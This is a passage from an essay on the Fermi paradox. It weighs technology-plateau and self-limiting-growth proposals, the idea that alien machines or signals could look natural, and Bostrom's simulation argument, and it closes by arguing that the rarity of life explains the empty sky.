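Other recent proposals put limits on technology. Corbet (2025), in *A Less Terrifying Universe?*, suggests that the galaxy contains a modest number of civilisations, perhaps 100,000, whose technology has levelled off not far above ours. A limit set by physics would apply to every civilisation and so pass Hart's test, but no known law forbids a Dyson sphere. Corbet's signs of a plateau include a fall in American energy use per person since 1979 and slower growth in supercomputer speed, but these trends cover only a few decades on one planet.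 Corbet also cites work by Balbi and Lingam on how waste heat limits growth. Overheating does limit industry on a planet's surface, but that is a reason to move the industry into space.

Corbet also has to explain why nobody sends self-copying probes, and suggests that civilisations fear what the probes might become and that explorers get bored after meeting enough civilisations like their own. Corbet admits that this may be the "weakest link" in the argument. For an even chance that none of 100,000 civilisations ever filled the galaxy with probes, each one's chance of doing so would have to be only about seven in a million. Boredom also wouldn't stop a civilisation that wanted the galaxy's matter rather than contact.

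IFLScience's *A New Slightly More Comforting Explanation for the Absence of Aliens* describes a proposal by Wong and Bartlett that civilisations either exhaust themselves through growth or undergo a "homeostatic awakening", in which they see where growth is leading and choose stability. This would explain the absence of aliens only if one or the other happened everywhere before any faction launched a self-copying probe, which would carry on without its makers. Centauri Dreams' *Cellular Cosmic Isolation* (2026) suggests that we could detect a civilisation for only a few decades before it destroyed itself, turned inward or became a society of machines. This might explain why radio telescopes have detected no one, but Reason's forecast begins only once minds have moved into machines.

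### Machines that look natural

We might also be looking at alien machinery without recognising it. Rees and Livio point out in Scientific American that modern compression makes signals look as much like noise as possible. An efficient sender would remove any pattern that distinguishes a message from noise, because such patterns are redundant, so we could receive a message without knowing it.

People have wondered whether the same might be true of matter, so that the best possible computer might look like a star. The random motions of atoms in a hot gas could hide a great deal of data, so examining the atoms wouldn't settle the question, but the gas's heat is more informative. A computer that looked exactly like the Sun would have to release its heat at the temperature of the Sun's surface. At Landauer's minimum, it could erase at most about an eighteenth as many bits per second as a 300-kelvin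 sphere around the same star. Anyone who wanted more computing would therefore build the sphere, which would glow in the infrared.

Bennett and colleagues added, not entirely seriously, that dark matter would be a good way to save mass for later, because it changes so little over time. However, the pattern in the background radiation shows that dark matter already existed when the universe was about 380,000 years old, which is too early for anyone to have made it.

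### Whether the sky is real

The simulation argument raises the possibility that the sky is part of a computer program. Bostrom (2001), in *Are You Living In a Computer Simulation?*, an early version of an article he published in 2003, argued that at least one of three statements must be true:

1. Almost no civilisation at our level survives to a "posthuman" stage, at which it could turn planets into computers.
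2. Almost no posthuman civilisation runs many simulations of its own ancestors.
3. We are almost certainly living in a simulation.

Let *f* be the fraction of civilisations that become posthuman, *g* the fraction of those that are interested in simulating their ancestors, and *n* the average number of simulations that each interested civilisation runs. If each simulation contains as many people as one real history, the simulated share of all people with experiences like ours is

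*fgn* / (*fgn* + 1).

If one civilisation in a thousand becomes posthuman, one in a thousand of those is interested in running simulations, and each interested civilisation runs a billion, then *fgn* is 1,000 and 99.9% of people like us are simulated.

Bostrom had reason to think that *n* could be enormous. He estimated that simulating all the thoughts in human history would take 10³² to 10³⁵ operations, which a planet-sized computer could perform in less than a ten-millionth of a second. The simulation would need only the details that people might notice, so distant stars would take very little computing.

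The second statement has to pass something like Hart's test. Bostrom observed that it is true only if practically no posthuman civilisation contains even a few rich individuals who want to run simulations and are free to do so. Because we know so little, he thought it reasonable to divide belief roughly evenly among the three statements, and he did not conclude that we live in a simulation.

In the Fight Aging! essay, Reason calls the simulation argument the only self-consistent solution to the Fermi paradox that doesn't depend on science we are missing. But living in a simulation explains an empty sky only if the simulators had some reason to leave out other civilisations. Pieri offers one, arguing that simulations that need less computing are more likely, so we should expect never to travel between the stars or meet another intelligent species. Bostrom's simulation argument also assumes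 that a suitable program would be conscious, which he admits is somewhat controversial.

The simulation argument also undermines the rest of Reason's essay. If our world is a program, our light cone holds no matter of its own for our descendants to convert. Bostrom noted that simulating even one posthuman civilisation might take too much computing, in which case we should expect the simulators to end the program when we were about to become posthuman.

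The rarity of intelligent life is a counterexample to Reason's claim. Suppose that life begins on only one habitable planet in 10²⁵, which is well within the present uncertainty about its chemistry. The observable universe has about 10²² stars, so a region of that size would usually contain no life. In a large enough universe life would still begin somewhere, and anyone who evolved there would see no sign of other civilisations. This account is consistent and needs no new law of nature. It also passes Hart's test, because there are no other civilisations whose motives need explaining.

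Reason might reply that the cause of such rarity would be what we have yet to understand. But chemists already know that they haven't measured how often life begins, and a low value would not contradict anything else they know. Nobody has measured how many ancestor simulations anyone runs, either.
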